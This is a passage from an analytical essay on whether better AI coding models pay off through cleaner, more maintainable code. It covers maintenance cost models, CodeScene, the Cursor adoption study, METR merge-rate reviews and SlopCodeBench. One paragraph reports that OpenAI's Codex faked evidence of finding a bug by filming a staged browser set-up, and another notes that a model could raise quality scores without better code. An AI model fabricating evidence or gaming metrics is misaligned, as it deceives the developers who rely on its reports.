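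Researchers at CodeScene, a company that sells software for measuring code quality, defend this conclusion most clearly. They claim that returns increase near the top of a scale that measures code quality rather than model capability.

### Shore's arithmetic

Programmers spend part of their time on maintenance, such as fixing bugs, tidying code and updating outside libraries. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore supposes that each month of writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days each year after that. The numbers are illustrative, though they match his experience as a consultant to startups that slowed down after five to nine years. At these rates, a team would spend more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months, and after ten years it would have only about an eighth left for new work.

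Now suppose the team adopts an agent in its fourth year and doubles its output. If each unit of new code also needs twice as much maintenance, each month of work adds four times as much maintenance as before. The team's productivity falls back to its old level after 5 months and soon drops below what it would have been without AI. If each unit needs the same maintenance as before, each month of work adds twice as much, and the gain lasts 19 months. To keep the maintenance added each month from rising, a team that produces g times as much code needs each unit to take 1/g as much maintenance, which is half in this example.

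The 19-month figure makes the agent look worse than it is, because a team without AI would also have slowed down in that time. In Shore's model, the team with the agent stays ahead of the team without it for years.

*Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* (Angel, 2026) applies the same multiplication to bugs. A team that makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them defective, has 10 defects. If an agent lets it make 800 changes a month at the same defect rate, the team has 80 defects. The rate would have to fall to 1.25% to bring the number back to 10. The 700 extra changes may be worth the extra defects, but only if the team also has more time to fix bugs.

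In Shore's model, each halving of maintenance work brings a larger gain than the last, at least at first. If code needs twice as much maintenance as he normally assumes, maintenance takes up more than half the team's time after 10 months. With the normal amount this happens after 31 months, and with half the normal amount after 68, so the first halving delays it by 21 months and the second by 37. The share of time left for new work after ten years rises from about 5% to 12.5% and then 35%. Further halvings must eventually bring smaller gains, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

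In a postscript, Shore mentions that AI could also satisfy his rule by speeding up maintenance itself. If an agent doubles the output of new code and halves the time each maintenance job takes, total maintenance time stays level, even though the code is no better designed.

### When each change makes the next one dearer

Bad design also raises the cost of new features. In the online shop with two tables of postage rates, anyone who adds a country has to find and edit both. Suppose the first change to a codebase costs 1 unit of work, and each change makes the next one dearer by a fraction d. The cost of n changes is then

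C(n) = ((1 + d)ⁿ − 1) / d

and a team with a budget of B units can afford

n = ln(1 + B·d) / ln(1 + d)

changes.

| d | Cost of 100 changes | Changes for 1,000 units | Cost of the next change after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 312 | 154 | 21 |
| 1% | 170 | 241 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 129 | 359 | 6 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

A team that wants exactly 100 changes saves 142 units when d falls from 2% to 1% but only 70 when it falls from 1% to zero, so its returns to better design diminish. A team with 1,000 units to spend gets 87 more changes from the first drop and 759 more from the second, so its returns accelerate.

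The two teams get different results because one stops after making its 100 changes, while the other uses the work it saves to make more. The last column shows how much work those further changes take. A spare unit of work completes about a twentieth of a change at d = 2% and a whole change at d = 0.

As with the extra projects under Amdahl's law, the extra changes have to be worth making. A team maintaining a payroll program that needs a few updates a year is closer to the team with 100 changes, while a startup that expects to develop one product for a decade is closer to the team with the fixed budget.

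If each new model halves d instead of cutting it by a fixed amount, the fixed budget covers 154, 241, 359, 502, 649 and then 777 changes. The gain grows over the first four halvings and then shrinks, because 1,000 units can never cover more than 1,000 changes. So returns per halving accelerate only while d is fairly large, and nobody has measured d well for AI-written code.

### Increasing returns on a code-quality scale

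Borg, Pruvost and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing, not Diminishing*, studied how the returns to code quality change as quality rises in real projects. They used CodeScene's CodeHealth score, which rates each file from 1 to 10. A file loses points for patterns called code smells, such as duplicated code, deeply nested conditions or a function that does too many jobs. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or more. The data covered 46,211 files from 79 private software projects and included the number of bugs linked to each file and the time developers spent on issues that touched it.

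The average number of bugs fell as scores rose from 1 to 5, stayed level up to about 8 and then fell again. Development time fell steadily from a score of 4 upwards. Borg and colleagues combined the two in a simple formula for value:

value = capacity × (1 − share of unplanned work)

Capacity is inversely proportional to development time, and unplanned work is proportional to the number of bugs. In all six plotted scenarios, the value curve got steeper near the top of the scale. For teams that started with poor or middling code, it steepened sharply from a score of 8.

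The evidence for that shape is thin. The fitted curves explain only 3.8% of the variation in bugs and 0.6% of the variation in development time. Straight lines explain 3.2% and 0.5%, so the curves fit only slightly better. Borg and colleagues chose curves partly because they expected different behaviour at the extremes. On the "broken windows" theory, developers work to keep clean code clean but stop caring about code that is already a mess. The data also lacked file sizes, which matter because a short file has less room for either smells or bugs. Three of the four researchers worked at CodeScene, and every project belonged to one of its customers. The researchers present the result mainly as a way to start discussions.

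Part of the acceleration would appear even if the data followed straight lines. If the time per issue falls in equal steps from 10 hours to 8, 6 and 4, a developer with 40 hours resolves 4, 5, 6.7 and 10 issues. The increases grow because the formula divides by time, which measures value as a team with a fixed budget would. That is reasonable if there is always more work to do, but because the formula itself produces an upward bend, the study does not independently confirm the cost-growth model.

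### How much messy code slows agents down

If agents cope with messy code better than people do, d is smaller for them, and a model that writes cleaner code brings them less benefit. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, half of them healthy by CodeHealth's standard. They asked models to refactor each program (improve its structure without changing what it does) and then ran its tests. They gave 1,000 of the programs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, once directly and once inside the agent Claude Code. The table shows the share of programs that failed their tests after refactoring, for those two set-ups and for two of the five smaller models.

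| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 |

All five smaller models broke unhealthy code significantly more often than healthy code, but the difference for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code could be due to chance. The gap in failure rates shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 1 as the tools get better, which suggests that bad design matters less and less. But the ratio between the rates hardly changes, which suggests that even strong agents fail about a third more often in unhealthy code. The stronger tools were tested on only 1,000 programs, too few to tell which interpretation is right.

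Claude Code's low failure rate is also partly due to its small changes. In more than 60% of the programs that still passed their tests, it left the CodeHealth score unchanged, usually because it had only renamed variables or tidied the formatting. Sonnet 4.5 without the agent made bolder changes, which raised the score of 69% of the unhealthy programs without breaking a test but lowered it in about a quarter of the healthy programs that it didn't break. These contest programs of 60 to 120 lines are far easier to restructure than a large product in which many files depend on each other.

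Messy code also makes agents slower and more expensive to run, even when nothing breaks. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that a model has to read less code for each change when a project is well structured. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests written by agents and found that agents use more tokens each time they review unhealthy code. Most of the extra token use seems to come with large files that mix unrelated jobs, so refactoring should save money only if it changes the code's structure and not just its health score.

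### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

The most direct evidence on whether AI-written code slows later work comes from a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had added Cursor's settings files between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months.

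In the first month, adopters of Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed up. Most of the extra warnings came from the codebases being larger. But even after allowing for size and growth, Cursor was associated with code that was about 9% more complex.

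He and colleagues also estimated that a 1% rise in complexity cut the next month's new code by about 0.7%. At that rate, the 42% rise would cut it by roughly 22%. This substantial drop supports the premise that bad design makes later changes harder, but it is too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared. That would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity. He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, the projects did produce more code.

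The tools in the study date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how complex today's agents' code is. They do suggest that a model whose code added no complexity would have been worth noticeably more to these projects, even if it had written code no faster.

### Whether design skill keeps up

The argument holds only if the next gains in capability go into design. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says he thinks models' taste, meaning their ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, lags behind their general ability. This is a reason to doubt that most of the gains will go into design. He finds that taste is often the main bottleneck on loosely specified software tasks, and that it limits code quality even when the specification is very clear.

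The slower progress may be due to how models acquire taste. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then on tasks where it gets rewards for success (reinforcement learning). Greenblatt suggests that taste comes either from pretraining, which improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, because taste doesn't carry over well between fields.

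Suppose d would halve with every 10-point gain on the ECI if design skill kept up with the index. At 15 points a year, each halving would take 8 months. If design skill improves 2.5 times more slowly, each halving takes 25 points, or 20 months. A given improvement in design is still worth as much, but each ECI point brings a smaller improvement. Returns can therefore accelerate with design skill and still be modest per point of general capability.

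Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he expects that fast progress in pretraining in 2026 could remove these bottlenecks quickly. He has since found ways of running his agents that he thinks would have made the code in his large projects mostly acceptable. Training models on code quality could also speed up improvement. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* points out that a computer can check many aspects of code quality, so developers should be able to train models on them, although the field has no widely accepted benchmark for this. A model trained this way could, however, learn to raise its score without improving the code's structure.

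### Cleaning up afterwards

Good design matters less if a team can fix bad design with little effort. Willison argues that much technical debt is simple but time-consuming to fix, and that shipping worse code with agents is a choice. Kiehl, in *Evolving Thoughts on AI*, says he can now take on large refactorings with confidence. He often makes the first edit by hand and then has Claude repeat it throughout the codebase.

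Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter service Buttondown, replies to Shore in Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly* (2026). He accepts that maintenance limits productivity but denies that agents must make maintenance worse. He recommends scoring the friction in routine jobs. Opening a pull request, for example, might score one point for every ten seconds of waiting for tests and ten for every manual check. Duke has spent most of his time with agents on lowering such scores, and found the benefits disproportionately large. He warns that coding agents will nearly always respond that the next feature is a good idea, and that teams that used to think hard before spending a week on a feature will approve one that takes only an afternoon.

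The cost-growth model can show how much cheap repair changes the result. Suppose the team can pay at any time for a cleanup that brings the cost of a change back to 1 unit, and times these cleanups as well as possible. A budget of 1,000 units then buys the following numbers of changes.

| d | No cleanup | Cleanup costs 100 units | Cleanup costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 154 | 309 | 601 |
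| 1% | 241 | 407 | 686 |
| 0.5% | 359 | 510 | 760 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without cleanups, a team with perfect design gets 6.5 times as many changes as a team at d = 2%. With cleanups at 10 units, it gets only 1.7 times as many. Returns to lower d still accelerate, but much less is at stake. (In practice, the price of a cleanup grows with the codebase, so large old systems are closer to the left of the table.)

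The table also shows that models can raise value by getting better at cleanup, even if the code they write is no cleaner. At d = 2%, cutting a cleanup from 100 units to 10 nearly doubles the number of changes. A model that can clean up well also improves all the code that people and earlier models left behind. If one generation of models is the first to do this well, owners of old software could see a large gain all at once.

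*What AI coding benchmarks don't measure* calls relying on this a bet rather than a maintenance strategy. The port of Bun makes the bet look better, but its agents had a thorough test suite and kept the old behaviour instead of working out a better design. Greenblatt had to remind his agents periodically to clean up their code, even though this was already in his instructions. Some of the information a messy project has lost also can't be recovered from the code. If nobody recorded why two parts of a system treat refunds differently, even an excellent model can't tell whether the difference is a mistake or a legal requirement.

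### Testing in place of review

A team may be able to reduce rare bugs by testing more instead of waiting for a better model. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu bases this view on his years at Centaur, a small company that designed processors. Its engineers did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and most of them generated new random tests. According to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

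In this method, which programmers call fuzzing, a program generates many random inputs and checks that certain rules always hold. For the online shop, it could fill thousands of baskets, choose a random destination country for each, and check that the order confirmation and the checkout show the same postage. It would detect the second rate table as soon as somebody updated only one of the two.

Luu is comfortable shipping agents' code without human review if the testing is this strong. He estimates that Centaur spent about 55% of its effort on testing, and says the method has since worked on every kind of software where people told him it couldn't. His account is personal experience from one unusual company, but it gives good reason to doubt that only better models can make review unnecessary. A team with tests like Centaur's could get below the flaw rate at which review stops being worthwhile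 even with a weaker model, and would then gain less from a stronger one.

Today's models don't write such tests on their own, and Luu considers the tests they write by default poor. A fuzzer written by a model usually finds real bugs within minutes, but it misses basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. Agents can also fake evidence. In 2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to show that it had found the change that introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it, but it had filmed an artificial browser set-up built to show that result. Luu has not yet found a way for agents to keep improving their own testing without outside feedback, such as occasional human advice or user reports.

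Fuzzing also doesn't show whether code is easy to change. When agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, Luu warns, any quality that isn't enforced will quickly get worse, and ordinary tests don't enforce good design. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in September, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. He said the company's safeguards include daily fuzzing, automated reviews and automated refactoring, and warned that without them a team can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain.

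## Measuring the quality of a single change

Cherny's standard, that Claude's production code should be better than human code, requires a way to compare two pieces of code that both work. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for comparing human and AI code, most research on AI-generated code has only checked whether programs meet their specification. Researchers can also compute measures from the code's text, have people or models rate it, or ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge it. The text measures take almost no effort to compute. Getting a maintainer's decision takes a lot of effort, but it reflects the change's value much more closely.

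### Complexity and duplication

Static measures are numbers that a tool computes from code without running it. One of the most common is cyclomatic complexity. For a single function, it is the number of decision points plus one, where a decision point is a place at which the code can go one of two ways. Here is a function that the online shop might use for postage:

```
def postage(country, weight):
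    if country == "Norway":
        price = 12
    elif country == "Japan":
        price = 20
    else:
        price = 8
    if weight > 5:
        price = price * 2
    return price
```

The function checks for Norway, for Japan and for heavy parcels. These three decision points give it a complexity of 4. If a programmer moves the prices into a table indexed by country, only the weight check remains. The complexity falls to 2 and stays there however many countries the shop adds, which is a real improvement. But the complexity also falls if she deletes the weight check and undercharges for every heavy parcel. If she splits the original function in two, one for the country and one for the weight, the average per function falls from 4 to 2.5, although the code is no simpler.

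Checkers usually measure duplication as the share of lines that also appear elsewhere in the project. They compare text, so they find copied code but miss a second table of postage rates that an agent adds in a different layout.

These numbers predict bugs and maintenance work poorly for any one file, as the weak fits in CodeScene's study showed. In the Cursor study, rising complexity slowed projects down. The two results are compatible because an effect too small to notice in one file can add up across a project. The CodeScene result is the relevant one for judging a single change.

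### AI-written code in real projects

By most static measures, AI-written code is similar to human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared about 19,800 files written with AI and about 36,500 written by people. The average function had a complexity of 2.62 in the AI files and 2.47 in the human files, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations. The AI files were about 30% longer (171 lines of code versus 132), and their functions had more statements (8.2 versus 5.6).

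The clearest difference was in duplication. About 17% of the lines in AI files also appeared in another file, compared with 25% in human files. The paper interprets the human figure as systematic reuse, such as shared templates, and the AI figure as code written afresh for each task. But duplicated code is a standard code smell, so the copied lines could equally count against the human programmers. The checker also doesn't detect when an agent rewrites an existing function in different code, which is close to the complaint of the architect who replied to Marcus.

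A later version of the paper compares AI files with human files of similar size, in the same language and from the same project. Matching by size removes most of the difference in length by design. The two groups still look similar in structure, but some other results change. Originally, both groups had almost the same share of comments, about 18%, but in the matched comparison the AI files have more. The AI files also originally triggered twice as many high-severity security alerts per thousand lines (0.93 compared with 0.46), but in the later version the security differences depend on the programming language. The study is therefore not enough to support a general claim that AI code is less secure.

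The study also followed what happened after each commit (a saved set of changes). AI-involved commits were smaller and touched less of the project, but they needed more follow-up changes. Developers may have been correcting the AI's work, or they may use AI mostly on parts of a project they are still changing. On the day of the commit, neither the static measures nor the tests would have shown this extra work or structural erosion, the gradual decay of a codebase's design over many changes.

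*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured the issues that AI commits add and remove. The study collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects, all with an AI tool recorded as author or co-author, and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with rates from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Code smells made up 89% of the issues. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

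Only 0.5% of the commits introduced a correctness issue, such as using a variable that doesn't exist. That is well below the 2% flaw rate at which skipping review was worthwhile in the earlier example, but a checker that never runs the code misses most of the errors that matter, like charging the wrong postage to Norway.

About 23% of the issues were still in the latest version of the code. Liu and colleagues regard them as lasting debt. Some probably are, but developers may also leave an unused variable alone because it does no harm. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer issues behind. It also pools all versions of each tool, so it can't show whether stronger models write cleaner code.

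### Human and model reviewers

A human reviewer can notice the second table of postage rates. To keep opinions about AI out of the ratings, researchers hide who or what wrote each piece of code, although its style may still reveal the author. Reviewers can still disagree with each other, and how well they agree depends on the question. When two of Liu's colleagues judged whether the checkers' warnings pointed to real issues, they agreed on 95 of 99. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

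Judging whether a whole change is good enough is harder. When METR showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the same changes about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches.

Detecting small differences between models therefore takes many reviews. Reviewers would have to judge about 1,600 changes from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% acceptance rate from a 55% one.

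A language model can rate that many changes cheaply, but its errors are more systematic than a person's. Model judges tend to give higher ratings to the first of two answers, to longer answers, and to answers written by themselves or a closely related model. Asking twice with the order swapped easily corrects the first bias, but the others are harder to remove. If AI code is longer, a judge biased toward length will rate it higher whatever its quality. A judge from the same family as the writer may also misread the task in the same way and mark the mistake as correct. Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended tasks, which a Claude model graded, could be too high for this reason.

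Researchers can test a judge on changes that maintainers have already accepted or rejected. They should check its accuracy separately for each model, because a judge that is more lenient towards newer models would make progress look faster than it is.

### METR's study of merge decisions

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains pytest. The pull requests were for 95 tasks from these three projects, out of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks were small, and the original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The pull requests were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

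METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it was when the bug was reported, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers reviewed the changes as they normally would, with two exceptions. They didn't have the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. They also ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave a main reason.

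METR counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. A check of failed changes for 27 bug reports found only one where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit of the tests suggests that the true share of such cases could be higher.

Before any adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable change was a third to a half of the share that passed the tests. METR then divided the merge rates by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human changes, so that 100% would match the human changes. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below the pass rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7.

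That standard error doesn't include the uncertainty about the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than METR's figure implies.

The maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests because they didn't fix the reported problem. Other reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the project. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but for many tasks on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it wrote working solutions that the maintainers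 rejected only for their quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

The models may be able to write acceptable code despite these rejections. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

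| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judge success. This sixfold fall is consistent with a gap of 24 percentage points if success declines slowly as tasks get longer. On the logistic curve that METR uses for horizons, with a shallow slope of β = 0.5, a model with a 50-minute horizon succeeds on 71% of 8-minute tasks. If a stricter standard lowers that rate by 21 points, to 50%, the model's horizon falls to 8 minutes.

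Part of the fall may come from the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR doesn't describe adjusting the horizons for the 68% baseline. Without an adjustment, a model whose work was as good as the human solutions would be accepted only about 68% of the time, which leaves little room before its success rate drops below 50%. SWE-bench also gives only rough ranges for how long its tasks take, and the tasks don't differ much in length. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

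### Whether merge rates are rising

METR drew a gently rising line through the merge rates, which rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rates (standard error 5.5). METR considers this weak evidence of slower progress. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than pass rates.

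*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the merge rates don't support a rising line. Its author sees a possible step up towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that. The post compares the two shapes using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each shape to four of the five models, predicts the fifth model's merge rate and squares the error. Leaving out each model in turn and averaging the squared errors gives a Brier score, where lower is better. The rising line scored 0.0129, the step 0.0117 and a flat line 0.0100. The author concluded that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year.

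The scores are too close to support that conclusion. Their square roots give the size of a typical error, which is 11.4 percentage points for the rising line, 10.8 for the step and 10.0 for the flat line. Each score is an average of only five errors. The author also chose the step after looking at the chart, which gives it an advantage. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the step, so when the test removes that model, no data remain to estimate the lower level.

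The flat line's success is also weak evidence against progress. With so few models, one unusual result can easily tilt a sloping line, so a flat line can predict better even when the true rate is rising. A merge rate of 30% on 95 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, or 7 after the adjustment for the human baseline. With noise of that size and five evenly spaced models, the flat line has the lower expected error unless the true merge rate rises by more than about 3 points per model, or about 12 points from the first model to the last.

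Several people who replied to the post questioned the choice of models. One pointed out that the series goes from Sonnet to Sonnet to Opus to GPT-5 and back to Sonnet, so it mixes product lines and doesn't always use a company's best model. The same person said that most people had noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out too late for METR's study. Another suggested that models improve in occasional jumps, perhaps once a year, while harnesses improve steadily. METR used one harness throughout, so its study would miss improvements in harnesses.

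METR's own breakdown is a better reply. A merge rate counts a change that doesn't work and a change with clumsy code as equal failures. Opus 4 turned many of the first kind into the second. The merge rate doesn't show that progress, but a maintainer willing to tidy up a working change would have noticed it.

The author answered the point about newer models in a postscript. People had also claimed large improvements throughout 2025, and the author thought METR's data had proved them wrong. The author knew of nobody who had measured merge rates for models after Sonnet 4.5 as carefully as METR had.

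### What the merge rates imply about returns

Suppose capability is the number of tasks on which a model passes the tests, and value is the number of changes that maintainers would merge. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, the number of passes rose from 51 to 63. If the step is right, those 12 extra passes added no changes that maintainers would merge, so returns over that stretch were zero. On the step-shaped view, value stays flat like this between two thresholds, but the flat stretch doesn't show how large the next jump will be.

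If the gentle rise is right, each extra pass brought less than one extra merged change. That alone doesn't mean diminishing returns, because a slow rise can still be linear, and five noisy merge rates aren't enough to tell whether this one is.

Returns could still accelerate on this scale because maintainers reject some changes that pass the tests. If they reject half of them, a new model could double the number of merged changes without passing any more tests. Sonnet 4.5 may be a small example. It passed only 3 more tasks than Opus 4, but its changes were better written, and its horizon based on maintainers' decisions was 8 minutes instead of 4. Both horizons are very uncertain, so the doubling could easily be noise. Any acceleration of this kind would also appear only on the test-based scale, which doesn't measure code quality.

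None of the five models was near the top of the range. Even Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only about two thirds of the tasks, and maintainers rejected so much of the models' passing work that they would still have had to read every change. Better models could therefore reduce rejections and rework, but none of the five was close to good enough for a project to skip review.

Giving the same 95 tasks to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't settle the question. Some of the solutions may be in the newer models' training data, so the models might reproduce fixes the projects have already merged. A fair test would need recent bug reports, with human-written fixes from the same period as a baseline. Maintainers would also have to review the old models' changes again alongside the new models' changes because, as METR warns, maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of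 the code.

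## Measuring how a codebase holds up over many changes

A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change can only guess how it will affect later work. A direct test of design therefore requires making further changes to the same code. Several recent benchmarks do this by giving an agent a series of tasks, each of which depends on the code it has just written. Researchers record whether the agent does worse on later tasks and whether those tasks cost more.

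### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own program so far, but no record of its earlier sessions. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program must accept and output, so the agent has to choose how to structure the code.

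One problem, code_search, is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by structure. Given a pattern like print(X), the tool must find every call to print and record the argument that appears in place of X. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

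An agent can pass the first checkpoint with one loop that opens every Python file and searches its text. If the loop contains details specific to Python, the agent has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If the details for each language are kept separate, a new language needs only a small addition. The third checkpoint is a harsher test, because a text search can't reliably recognise the structure of code. By the fifth checkpoint, one solution handled every kind of search in a single 117-line function.

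Orlanski and colleagues measure this kind of decay with a score they call structural erosion. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 80 between them, so erosion is 0.67. If the agent splits the large function into four parts with complexities below 10, erosion falls to zero.

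The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew over eight checkpoints from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92, and its mass became about 18 times as large. The agent had stopped using Python's standard tool for reading command-line options and written its own code for seven options, with two almost identical branches for each.

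### Results by model

The benchmark's versions include different models and report different figures. The newest version of the paper covers 15 models and scores each checkpoint in three ways. A strict pass requires every test to succeed, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated pass leaves out the earlier tests, and a core pass requires only the behaviour that the specification states or shows. The table gives results for seven of the models.

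| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
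| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict scores are low partly because the hidden tests include cases the agent has to infer. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they give no scores for human programmers, so it is unclear how well a good engineer would do.

OpenAI's models wrote cleaner code with each release, but Anthropic's did not. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, core passes rose by 8 points while erosion and verbosity got slightly worse. At least for Anthropic's models, this fits Greenblatt's view that taste lags behind general ability.

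Across all runs, erosion rose in 77% of the sequences and verbosity in 75.5%. From the first checkpoint to the last, the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold and the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Some of that decline would happen even with perfect code, since the later checkpoints involve harder tasks and a larger program.

Erosion barely predicted whether agents passed the next checkpoint (correlation −0.02) and only weakly predicted that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The program's length was a better predictor of both, at −0.21 and 0.50. These later figures give little support to the claim in *slop code bench*, an early post about the benchmark, that agents' progress is constrained when erosion accumulates.

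### Human projects and better prompts

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same two scores for 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. The verbosity gap comes partly from the scoring method, because the researchers based many of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, and such a list can miss the wasteful habits of human programmers. The agents' programs were also new and small, while the human projects included large frameworks with decades of history.

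The agents and the human projects differed less in how often their code worsened over time than in their average scores. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough data and in 75.5% of the agents' sequences. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects and 77% of the sequences. The agents' scores worsened five to seven times as fast per step, but each agent step added a whole feature to a small program, while each human step was the interval between two sampled commits in an often much larger codebase.

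The researchers also tried two other prompts on three GPT models. In the first, they told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and other common faults, and in the second, to plan before writing code. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. Most of the code still got worse at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the sequence with the first prompt.

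Better prompts therefore made the code less eroded and verbose at the start, but its quality still declined. In the cost-growth model, a cleaner start is a one-off saving, while slower decay saves more with every change. An AI model whose code stopped decaying could therefore be worth much more than a good prompt.

The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, but GPT-5.4's fell by only 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex's didn't change. There were only 196 checkpoints in 36 problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

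### SWE-CI

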